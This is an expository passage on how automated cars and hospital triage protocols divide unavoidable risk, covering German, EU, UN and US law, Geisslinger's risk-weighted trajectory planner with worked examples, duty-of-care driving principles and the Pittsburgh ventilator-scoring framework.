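The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries look contradictory. A car that steers towards one person because three are on the other path seems both to offset people against each other and to reduce injuries.

The commission's answer begins with a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. It held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere instruments and violate their dignity.

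The Ethics Commission thought lawmakers should respect this ruling, but that programming a car was different. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who will stand on which path. A rule that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest at that point, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

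The argument depends on the condition "in equal measure", which real traffic may not meet. Suppose a region has 900,000 pedestrians who always walk in threes and 100,000 cyclists who always ride alone. Each year there are ten emergencies in which a car must hit either three pedestrians or one cyclist, killing everyone it hits. In five of them the pedestrians are in the car's lane, and in the other five the cyclist is.

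| Rule | Pedestrians killed | Cyclists killed | Risk per pedestrian | Risk per cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 15 | 5 | 17 in a million | 50 in a million |
| Hit the smaller number | 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 in a million |

A rule of hitting fewer people halves the deaths but doubles the risk to each cyclist. Cyclists who knew these figures would have no selfish reason to agree to the rule in advance. So a designer who relies on the commission's argument has to simulate the outcome for each group of road users as well as the total.

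The Ethics Commission refused to apply the argument to the emergency itself. It classed every killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong, and held that nobody has a duty to die for others, even if that is the only way to save them. But the manufacturer is not automatically liable for the wrong. The maker of an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise that risk, and the commission wanted the same principle for collision-avoidance systems.

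The commission's members could not agree about people who are already in danger. If three people are in the car's path and it can steer so that it hits only one of them, requiring it to do so seems reasonable. The commission leaned that way but asked for further studies. The 2006 judgment makes this position harder to defend in Germany than it looks, because the court held that the passengers on the hijacked plane had no weaker right to life for being already in danger.

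### What the law took over

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every path endangers human life, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree added that a car may not put its occupants' protection ahead of other people's. This was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would put the people inside first.

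The Act therefore contains rule 7 and the part of rule 9 about personal features. It omits the ban on offsetting victims, and it doesn't require a car to protect the larger group. Suppose a car can't stop before hitting five people but could swerve and hit one person instead. One manufacturer could program it to stay in its lane and another to swerve, and both could argue that they comply with the Act.

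This gap is the Act's main weakness. If parliament doesn't choose, car companies will, without a public mandate to decide whose life to put at risk. The European Convention on Human Rights also obliges states to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable deaths. Over many accidents, banning cars from steering towards the smaller group or having them choose at random would lead to more deaths than a rule that protects the larger group. A state that prefers either of those policies should justify the extra deaths to the public. The hijacked plane is also not a close parallel, because a car in traffic usually compares probabilities of injury, and nobody intends it to kill anyone.

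Most German legal scholars would say that human dignity, which the constitution calls inviolable, strictly forbids offsetting lives against each other. The Convention appears neither to require nor to forbid a rule that protects the larger group. This is a reason to be cautious about what the law should require, but not a reason to leave the decision to each manufacturer.

International rules have the same gap. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles bans weighting people by personal characteristics or ranking those outside the car below those inside it. It also requires the car to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but a court or regulator could read "minimise" to include or exclude steering towards one person to spare several. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without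 causing another. Neither that regulation nor Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which uses a general safety standard, has a rule for when a car can avoid one collision only by causing another.

### Judging the approach instead of the crash

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an expert group advising the European Commission treats a dilemma as a limit case of risk management and tries to avoid a separate rule for the moment when every option harms someone. The group notes that the outcome of each option may be very uncertain, and that it is hard to pinpoint when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. It also thinks it may be impermissible to let a car actively choose to collide with a specific person.

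Under their proposal, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if two conditions hold. The car must have followed the group's ethical and legal principles, including those for sharing risk fairly, throughout the sequence that led to the crash. There must also have been no reasonable and practicable earlier action that would have prevented the dilemma. This default is meant partly to give manufacturers enough confidence to put their cars on the road.

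The car in the opening example would probably fail this test, because it could have stopped in time if it had passed the parked van at 30 km/h, which is neither unreasonable nor impracticable. An investigator can check this from the car's logs, which is an advantage over arguing about whether braking or swerving was right. The test is less useful to the engineer who writes the planner. If a car did everything right and must still choose between a cyclist and a motorcyclist, the test permits whatever the car's risk calculation favours, and that calculation still contains value weights.

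### Germany's triage law and how it fell

When the coronavirus pandemic began, Germany had no statute on triage, only recommendations from medical societies. People with severe disabilities complained to the constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, that this left them unprotected. In *Der Gesetzgeber muss Vorkehrungen zum Schutz behinderter Menschen* (2021), the court announced that parliament had violated the constitution. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability, and parliament had not ensured that disabled people would be protected from this when intensive care ran short.

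Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection against Infection Act. The Library of Congress's *Germany*, a summary by its legal staff, sets out the main provisions:

- Doctors could decide only by patients' current and short-term probability of survival.
- They could not count disability, age or frailty against a patient.
- They could not take intensive care away from one patient to give it to another.
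- Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

The law applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

In the ward with one ventilator and patients A, B and C, this law would have excluded any consideration of years of life, which would have removed C's main claim and the need to weight life-years. It would have left some doubt about whether to choose A, the most likely to survive on the ventilator, or B, who stood to gain the most from it, though the wording seems to favour A.

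The ban on withdrawing treatment mattered just as much. If A had arrived on Monday and B on Tuesday, A would have kept the ventilator whatever their chances of survival. The ban protects patients from losing treatment they already depend on, but it also means that when patients arrive one by one, the order of arrival decides many cases that the survival criterion appears to govern.

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. In a decision published in November 2025, the court agreed that section 5c infringed their freedom to practise their occupation. It found that the federal parliament had no power to pass such a rule, because the constitution leaves matters to the states unless it assigns them to the federation. According to the Library of Congress, this made the law void from the start, and two of the eight judges dissented. The court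 did not rule on the substance of the survival criterion or the ban on withdrawal, and the duty to protect disabled people that it laid down in 2021 still stands.

### What the German states have done since

The states have moved slowly. Within days of the decision, the federal and state disability commissioners called for uniform state laws so that survival would not depend on where a person lives (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). In reply to written questions from a member of the city's parliament, Berlin's government accepted that the states were now responsible and said it also wanted the same rules in all 16 of them (Wahlen, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). In Bremen, a Christian Democrat motion asked for a bill and for an interim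 rule until common standards exist (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, *Menschenwürde garantieren*, 2026).

In June 2026 the states' health ministers agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a statute that protects disabled people and gives doctors legal certainty. Seven months earlier the court had published its answer on who may legislate, but the ministers still commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can act themselves or whether a federal law is necessary after all (minutes in Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026).

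A hospital that buys triage software in the meantime has a constitutional principle to follow but no detailed statute. The cautious course is to keep the 2022 law's survival criterion and exclusions, because any new law must comply with the 2021 ruling. The ban on withdrawal is less certain to return in the same form, so the software should make it a setting that the hospital can change and should record who set it.

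### Civil-rights limits in the United States

American regulators reached similar limits by applying existing laws. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal funding, which includes most hospitals, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applies a similar ban to state governments. In March 2020 the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights warned that these laws still applied in a pandemic. Hospitals could not deny care because of stereotypes or judgments about a disabled person's quality of life or worth. They had to assess each patient individually on the best objective medical evidence.

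Disability groups filed complaints against several states' triage plans, and the states changed them. Alabama withdrew 2010 criteria that appeared to let hospitals refuse ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Pennsylvania removed criteria that automatically gave people with particular disabilities lower priority. Utah stopped considering long-term life expectancy. Because the states settled, no court decided exactly what the law forbids. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services put part of its position into a regulation, which bars hospitals from denying treatment because they believe a disabled person's life is worth less.

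Utah's revised plan and the German law of 2022 both rejected long-term life expectancy as a criterion, but the two countries differed over withdrawing treatment. New York's guidelines had doctors reassess ventilated patients after 48 and 120 hours and let them give the ventilator to someone else. The federal settlements did not end that practice in general, but they did protect people who live with a ventilator and bring their own to hospital, since a plan that let staff reassign it could have deterred them from seeking care.

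### When a permitted input stands in for a forbidden one

Deleting disability or age from the input data doesn't guarantee that a system ignores it. Many American plans used the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from zero to four, with higher scores meaning a worse outlook. The points for the brain come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye opening, speech and movement. A fully alert patient normally scores 15, but one whose lifelong disability prevents any speech scores 11, because speech then earns one point instead of five. SOFA converts that 11 into two points for brain failure, so the patient drops in the ranking even though nobody entered a disability. Utah's settlement required hospitals to make reasonable adjustments for cases like this.

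German disability organisations expect similar trouble with any new law. In its April 2026 position paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, the Deutscher Behindertenrat accepts that other illnesses may count if they directly affect a patient's chance of surviving intensive care. It opposes scoring patients on general frailty scales, and cites the court's concern that doctors might equate disability with illness or a poor prognosis. It proposes safeguards including written reasons for each assessment and a trained representative in each hospital to look after disabled patients' interests. The Behindertenrat is an advocacy group, but the Glasgow example suggests that its worry is justified.

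Designers can look for a stand-in by comparing patients who have the same score. If those with a speech disability survive more often than the others, the score is counting the disability as illness. If they survive equally often, the score predicts accurately, and the dispute is about whether the law permits an accurate prediction that disadvantages disabled people more. But patients denied a ventilator because of their score will often die, which makes the score look accurate. The comparison should therefore use data from times when every patient got treatment.

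A car can make the same mistake. Suppose it must hit one of two pedestrians, at the same speed either way, and its injury model predicts a 60% chance of serious injury for the shorter one and 40% for the taller one. A planner that minimises expected injury will steer towards the taller one. It has no data on age, but most children are shorter than most adults, so it will tend to hit adults rather than children.

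Removing height from the software altogether would go too far. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend slowing down and leaving more room around children and wheelchair users, and under the EU regulation that bans weighting by personal characteristics, cars should also take road users' vulnerability into account. A car can meet both demands if features such as height affect how carefully it approaches people, but not whom it hits once injury is unavoidable. No sharp line separates these two phases, so designers have to choose one, such as the moment when every remaining path carries more than a set chance of serious injury. An auditor can then swap the two pedestrians in simulation and check whether the car's choice depends on where the child is.

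### When the constraints exclude every option

The Ethics Commission described a highly automated car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. The car can go over the cliff and kill its occupant, or continue and risk killing the children. The commission refused to require car users to sacrifice themselves, which counts against going over the cliff. It also held that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people, which counts against continuing if the children are uninvolved. The commission did not say what the car should do, and used the example to question whether programmers should make such decisions at all.

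Numerical limits cause the same problem more often. Suppose designers forbid any path with more than a 10% chance of seriously injuring someone outside the car. In the opening example, the risks were 20% for braking and 15% for swerving, so the limit rules out both paths, but the car must still do something. Many planners then fall back on a default such as full braking in the lane. That may be sensible, but here it endangers the cyclist, and if a software engineer chose the default only to handle an error, nobody has judged whether that risk is acceptable.

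Constraints on reasons can also leave a hospital with no medical basis for choosing between patients. The Deutscher Behindertenrat would not let doctors compare survival chances among patients who all have a real prospect of surviving intensive care. If A, B and C all meet that standard, doctors can no longer use their medical data to choose between them. The hospital could still draw lots or go by order of arrival without breaking the ban. Designers can therefore prohibit the use of a feature without exception, as long as they provide another way to choose.

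A rule that forbids certain outcomes needs a fallback for cases in which every option breaks it. Designers can specify which constraint to break first, or have the system pick the option that exceeds the limit by the least. Either fallback ranks some values above others, so it needs the same approval as the constraints. The system should also log each time it uses the fallback. If that happens every week, the fallback has in practice replaced the constraints in these cases.

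## Dividing risk among road users

After a trajectory planner applies its hard constraints, it usually still has several permitted paths that put different people at risk, so it needs a rule for comparing those paths. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents such a rule in full, with formulas and open-source code.

### How the planner estimates risk

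At each moment the planner goes through four steps:

1. It generates a set of possible paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four validity levels, partly by whether they exceed a *maximum acceptable risk*.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that isn't empty.
4. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again.

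Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where each road user is heading and how uncertain that prediction is. The planner then calculates how likely the car is to be in the same place as that road user at the same time. This accounts for uncertainty about other people's movements, but not for sensor errors or imprecise steering.

Harm is a number between 0 and 1. The planner starts from Δv, the sudden change in velocity that a collision would cause. For a road user A who collides with B, where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel,

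Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

The square root is the relative speed of the two road users, and the fraction makes the change in velocity larger for the lighter one. Suppose a 1,500 kg car still travelling at 32 km/h hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 33 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

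An S-shaped curve then turns Δv into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The team fitted the constants to American crash records, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on where the impact lands. H is the estimated chance that the collision causes a serious injury, so a person with a risk of 0.10 has roughly a 10% chance of being seriously injured.

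The designers left out property damage and personal features such as age. They also declined to say whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. At high speeds, where a serious injury is almost certain, H is therefore close to 1 whether or not the victim is likely to die.

The planner uses the highest risk to a person at any moment along a path as that person's risk for the whole path. It doesn't add up the chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments because they aren't independent.

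In one of the paper's examples, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, so the car stays behind them. When some paths meet the limit, the planner chooses among them by adding together scores for risk, discomfort and delay, so the car may accept slightly more risk to arrive sooner. If no path meets the limit, the planner compares the paths by risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a number for the limit. They treat the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication of where to set it, but expect the public to accept automated cars only if they are much safer than human drivers.

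### Four ways to score the same risks

The risk part of the cost combines four terms, with weights w:

risk cost = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- The Bayes term J_B is the mean risk of all the road users the car has detected. Minimising it is the utilitarian choice.
- The equality term J_E is the mean difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- The maximin term J_M is the largest harm H that anyone would suffer in a collision, raised to a power γ (gamma) of at least 1. It ignores how likely the collision is.
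- The responsibility term J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for it. Subtracting this term makes the planner count less of the risk to people who caused the danger.

The preprint's version of this formula ends with J_B instead of J_R, the term its text describes. An engineer who copied it would cancel out the mean risk.

In this example, a cyclist again pulls out from behind a parked van, but the oncoming lane has a car in it instead of a motorcycle. On path 1, the automated car brakes in its lane. On path 2, it brakes and swerves over the centre line. On path 3, it steers into the back of the van. The numbers are invented. On each path, the largest harm falls on the person with the highest risk.

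| Path | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: brake | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2: swerve | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 3: hit the van | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.4 |

If nobody is responsible for the danger, J_R is zero and the costs are as follows:

| Cost | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes term alone | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
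| Equality term alone | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.093 | 2 |
| Maximin term alone, γ = 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 3 |
| All three, equal weights, γ = 1 | 0.907 | 0.783 | 0.543 | 3 |
| All three, equal weights, γ = 10 | 0.214 | 0.112 | 0.143 | 2 |
| All three, Bayes weight 20, γ = 10 | 0.974 | 1.062 | 1.093 | 1 |

Even with equal weights, the three terms have unequal influence on the result. The maximin term measures harm after a collision has happened, while the other two measure risks that are small because collisions are unlikely. With γ = 1, the maximin term is so much larger that it decides the result almost alone. Raising harm to the tenth power shrinks it (0.8 becomes 0.107), which lets the equality term decide the result. The traffic is identical in the last three rows, so only the settings determine whether the car brakes towards the cyclist, swerves towards the other driver or hits the van.

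The maximum acceptable risk can rule out all but one path, whatever the weights are. If a designer set it at 0.08 for each person, only path 2 would remain.

Path 2 does well on equality partly because it endangers the oncoming driver, who is safe on the other two paths. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, making a safe person less safe is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. A designer who gives the equality term a large weight should check how often the car endangers a safe person while also raising the total risk.

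Dividing by the number of road users lets people who are at no risk change the car's choice. Suppose the car also detects 17 pedestrians on the pavement who are safe whichever path it takes. The mean risk and the mean difference shrink because the planner now divides by 20 people and 190 pairs, but the largest harm stays the same. With equal weights and γ = 10, the three costs become 0.125, 0.050 and 0.023, so the car would switch from path 2 to path 3 and hit the van. Testers can catch this by adding bystanders to a simulated scene and checking whether the car still takes the same path.

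### Counting the careless for less

Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for holding road users responsible. Some break traffic rules. Some bring more danger into traffic than others, so every motor vehicle gets a small responsibility value r, however well its driver behaves. Some had more opportunity to act, like the rear driver in a rear-end collision.

The planner detects rule-breaking by calculating the area each person could legally reach. If a collision would happen outside that area, the person bears some responsibility for it, though the team leaves open how much each violation should count. One aim is to deter pedestrians, who might step out in front of the car if they knew it would always stop.

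Suppose the cyclist didn't look before pulling out, and the planner sets r at 0.5, so that it counts only half the cyclist's risk in the mean. With γ = 10 and the other weights at 1, the car brakes towards the cyclist once the Bayes weight passes about 5, instead of about 11. A doubtful judgement about carelessness could therefore decide who gets hit. The paper acknowledges that a pedestrian who runs into the street may be careless or running for their life, and that a planner has only limited information about the reason.

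These figures assume that J_R, like J_B, is divided by the number of road users, although the printed formula omits that division. Without the division, with three road users and r = 0.5, the Bayes and responsibility terms together would give a path a better score the more it endangered the cyclist. The omission is presumably a mistake, because the paper says that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

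### What the simulations showed

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. The other vehicles followed fixed courses whatever the car did, so the team left out the responsibility term. It gave the remaining principles equal weights. It compared the planner with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

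Most risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk lowered it for everyone. The ethical planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one, but lowered the risk to other people more, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car because a collision harms them more.

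This test favours the ethical planner because it uses the same risk estimates that the planner minimises. The advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was much less clear in the simulated crashes, which are a more independent check. The paper attributes this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger and colleagues call the equal weights an example. They say the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk still have to be set through social consensus among all road users, and that different countries may want different values. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger later took weights from a survey and again ran the planner in 2,000 scenarios.

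### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, doubt that the planner uses its principles properly. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

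Maximin seems open to the complaint about context. The philosopher John Rawls used the idea to compare societies' basic institutions by how well the worst-off group would live under each. The planner applies it to a few seconds of driving, and to one possible injury rather than anyone's prospects in life. On the maximin term alone, a 35% chance of the milder collision with the van is better than a 12.5% chance of the worse one with the cyclist, and would still be better if the cyclist's chance were one in a million.

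The complaint also correctly describes a conflict, since each of the three terms favours a different path in the example. But the planner's designers expected this. Their paper holds, as the EU expert group does, that no single principle is enough, and it uses weights to combine the principles. This is a fair reply only if someone can defend the weights. If every weight is 1 because that was the default, nobody can tell an injured passenger why the car hit the van.

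### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. They argue that risk can differ between two road users because a collision may hurt one more than the other, or because one knows less about what the other will do. The objection seems mistaken about severity, because the harm formula already gives the cyclist a far larger Δv than the car. The point about knowledge is stronger, because a driver with an automated car in the blind spot doesn't know it is about to cut in and so can't help prevent a collision.

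Their own planner has three settings. The egoistic one minimises the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic one minimises it from everyone else's, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. The collective setting is close to the Bayes term because it gives equal weight to everyone's risk of colliding with the car.

All three settings were tested in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenes recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car waited for that vehicle to pass. The collective car lost little time at the T-junctions, where it covered about 52 metres on average, almost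 as far as the egoistic one.

The altruistic setting had the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger than the collective setting did, but did not consistently make other people much safer.

These percentages describe modelled risk costs, not crashes. Other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the researchers chose by hand how uncertain the other road users were about its movements. The study is good evidence against a purely selfish planner, since the car greatly reduced the risk to others by accepting slightly more itself. It doesn't help a designer choose among the Bayes, equality and maximin terms, because it tested nothing like the last two.

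### Ranking claims

When risks are added together, many small ones can outweigh one large one. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called Ethical Valence Theory to avoid this. Each road user has a *claim* on the car, which is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. A *moral profile* determines how the car should respond to claims and valences when every action would harm someone or break a traffic rule.

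The paper describes two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence as long as the risk to the car's passengers isn't severe. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence isn't severe. A risk counts as severe if Δv passes a limit, for example 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.8 m/s for a head-on crash.

In the paper's test case, the car can hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall, and the pedestrian has the highest valence.

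| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the lower speed, neither hitting the wall nor hitting the pedestrian would cause severe harm, and each profile does what its name suggests. At the higher speed, both collisions would be severe, and each profile switches to protecting the other side. Somewhere between the two speeds, driving 1 km/h faster changes whom the car protects. An owner who chose the altruistic profile to protect children in the street would have a car that protected its passengers instead when a child's life was most at risk.

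Evans and colleagues present the profiles as a "what if" study and accept that such an abrupt switch may look extreme. They say endless compromises are possible. A designer could let protection shift gradually as the danger to the passengers grows, but would then have to decide again how much weight to give each side.

The example also ranks people by age, which the German ethics code forbids. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that ranking types of road user by vulnerability might be acceptable. That would keep pedestrians above car passengers without considering age.

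### Braking by default

Hölzer would avoid most of these calculations by making the car brake unless it can show that swerving is safe. To justify a swerve, the software would have to estimate reliably how much risk it adds. This is hard to do because other people may react unpredictably, the car may not have detected all of them, and leaving the road adds loose surfaces, obstacles and the danger of rolling over. Braking keeps this uncertainty low. Hölzer also argues that most real dilemmas would begin with someone breaking the law, and that it is questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against the lives of those who caused the danger.

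The UN regulation on automated lane keeping takes a similar line. It lets a car evade a collision only if:

- the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users
- it doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path
- it doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably.

In the three-path example, only path 1 meets these conditions. But suppose the oncoming car is further away, so that swerving carries risks of 0.03 for the occupant, 0.02 for the cyclist and 0.01 for the other driver. The total risk is half that of braking, but the occupant and the other driver each face slightly more risk than if the car braked. The car must brake if "at least as safe" applies to each person, but swerving meets the first condition if the phrase applies to everyone together. Regulators need to say which they mean, because engineers will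 have to program one or the other.

Krügel objects that a heuristic like "hitting the brakes" can't avoid the ethical questions, because automated cars also distribute risk in regular traffic. Braking in the lane is also a rule for sharing risk, and it puts most of the risk on whoever is in front of the car and some on the driver behind. Hölzer's case for braking is strongest for the last second before a crash, and only while predictions remain poor. Hölzer accepts the second limit and recommends braking until software can manage the uncertainty.

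### A duty of care to each person

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) takes its rule from American law, under which drivers owe a duty of care to everyone on the road. Read strictly, this means an automated car may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another, even if fewer people would get hurt. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who wrote the paper with colleagues at Ford, explained in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that if someone runs a red light, the car still owes that person a duty of care and must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them. But it has to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else.

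The car may break traffic rules to do this, such as by crossing a solid line or exceeding the speed limit. It may do so only if a collision is imminent and cannot be avoided lawfully, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre does not breach the duty to another road user. The paper bases this on the necessity defence, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. It also cites a Texas ruling that drivers may prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

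The planner applies these principles using three zones around the car. The outer zone protects ride comfort. The middle zone marks the shortest distance that satisfies the duty of care. That distance depends on speed, road surface and whether the other party is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The inner zone marks where a collision would happen, plus a small buffer. When someone enters the middle zone, one party has breached its duty to the other, but that alone doesn't entitle the car to break traffic rules.

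This approach doesn't require estimating how badly anyone would be hurt, which Gerdes considers practically impossible to do in time. It also treats careless people better than the responsibility term does. Geisslinger's planner would give less weight to the cyclist's risk, whereas Gerdes's car must still take full care to avoid harming the cyclist and is limited only in how it may do so.

In the three-path example, the duty of care rules out path 2, because swerving endangers an oncoming driver who did nothing wrong. Its implication for path 3 is less clear. Steering into the van almost removes the danger to the cyclist but shifts most of it to the occupant, who didn't create the conflict either. Gerdes says people find it unpalatable for a car to sacrifice its passengers, which suggests braking. The principles would be clearer if they included a limit on how much risk an occupant may bear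 for someone else.

They are also hard to apply when nobody is at fault. If the brakes fail with one pedestrian ahead and another in the only escape route, neither pedestrian created the conflict. The size of the middle zone is also a judgement about risk. If the zone extends 1 metre from the car, a swerve that passes another car at 0.9 metres breaches the duty of care, but one at 1.1 metres does not. An engineer has to choose that distance, just as someone has to choose the maximum acceptable risk for Geisslinger's planner.

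The duty of care is strictest in ordinary driving, where no collision is imminent. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues showed 18 experts an automated car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Overtaking was illegal because the road had solid double lines, but the opposite lane was empty and the passenger had a meeting to reach. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules. D'Amato and colleagues would keep the car behind the cyclist unless the law allowed an exception. They think a developer who believes a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer should raise this with the regulator.

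## Dividing scarce treatment among patients

A *triage protocol* is a set of rules for ranking patients when a hospital is short of ventilators. The hospital gives each patient points for each principle it accepts, adds up the points, and treats patients in order of their totals until the ventilators run out. During the coronavirus pandemic, many American hospitals and states borrowed from a framework written at the University of Pittsburgh.

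### How the Pittsburgh framework ranks patients

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) starts from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which depends on blood pressure, oxygen in the blood, platelet count, the Glasgow Coma Scale, bilirubin (a sign of liver trouble) and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues point out in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) that doctors designed the score to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, not to predict who would survive.

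The framework converts the SOFA total into one to four points and adds more points for patients who would die soon even if they recovered from the acute illness.

| Points | SOFA score | Life expectancy after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 6 | |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | under five years |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | under one year |

Total scores run from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest scores get priority. Hospitals may use the raw totals or sort patients into red (1–3), orange (4–5) and yellow (6–8) groups. Twice a day, hospital leaders decide which scores or groups qualify for intensive care. A triage officer who isn't treating the patients applies the scores. A family can appeal against a first refusal only by claiming that the score was miscalculated.

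Age breaks ties, in bands of 12–40, 41–60, 61–75 and over 75. Hospitals can also favour staff who are vital to the emergency response. If patients in the same colour group are still tied, the one with the lower raw score gets priority, and a lottery settles any remaining ties.

In the colour version, age can outweigh a difference in score as well as break ties. A 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 11 gets 3 points and a 41-year-old with a score of 2 gets 1 point. Both are red, and the age band is considered before the raw score, so the 40-year-old gets the ventilator. A hospital that chose colours to avoid acting on small differences in score could therefore decide who gets a ventilator by a one-year difference in age.

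The University of Pittsburgh's revised framework (2021) dropped the two points for a life expectancy under five years. It replaced SOFA with four bands of predicted risk of death, preferably from another severity score called LAPS2. It also subtracted one point for frontline essential workers and one for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods.

These changes can reverse the priority of two patients. Suppose patient A has 2 points for acute illness and about four years to live, while patient B has 3 points for acute illness and no life-limiting condition. Under the 2020 rules, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so B goes first because lower scores have priority. If their acute points stay the same under the 2021 rules, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so A goes first.

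The revised framework still gives the range of scores as 1 to 8, but an essential worker who lives in a deprived area and has the lowest risk of death scores −1. Software that raises every score below 1 to 1 would cancel the points subtracted to help that worker.

### The principles behind the points

The case for saving the most lives is easiest to see with lifeboats. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, retells the philosopher John Taurek's example of a coastguard who can reach either a boat with one person or a boat with five. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six people a 50% chance of rescue. Savulescu answers that people who didn't know which boat they would be in would prefer a rule of saving the five, because it gives each of them a five-in-six chance. In a survey by Savulescu's team, only 2 of 109 people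 chose the coin. The University of Pittsburgh's revised framework adds a reason that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. It holds that everyone has a claim to protection from premature death, and that a society that can't meet every claim should meet as many as possible.

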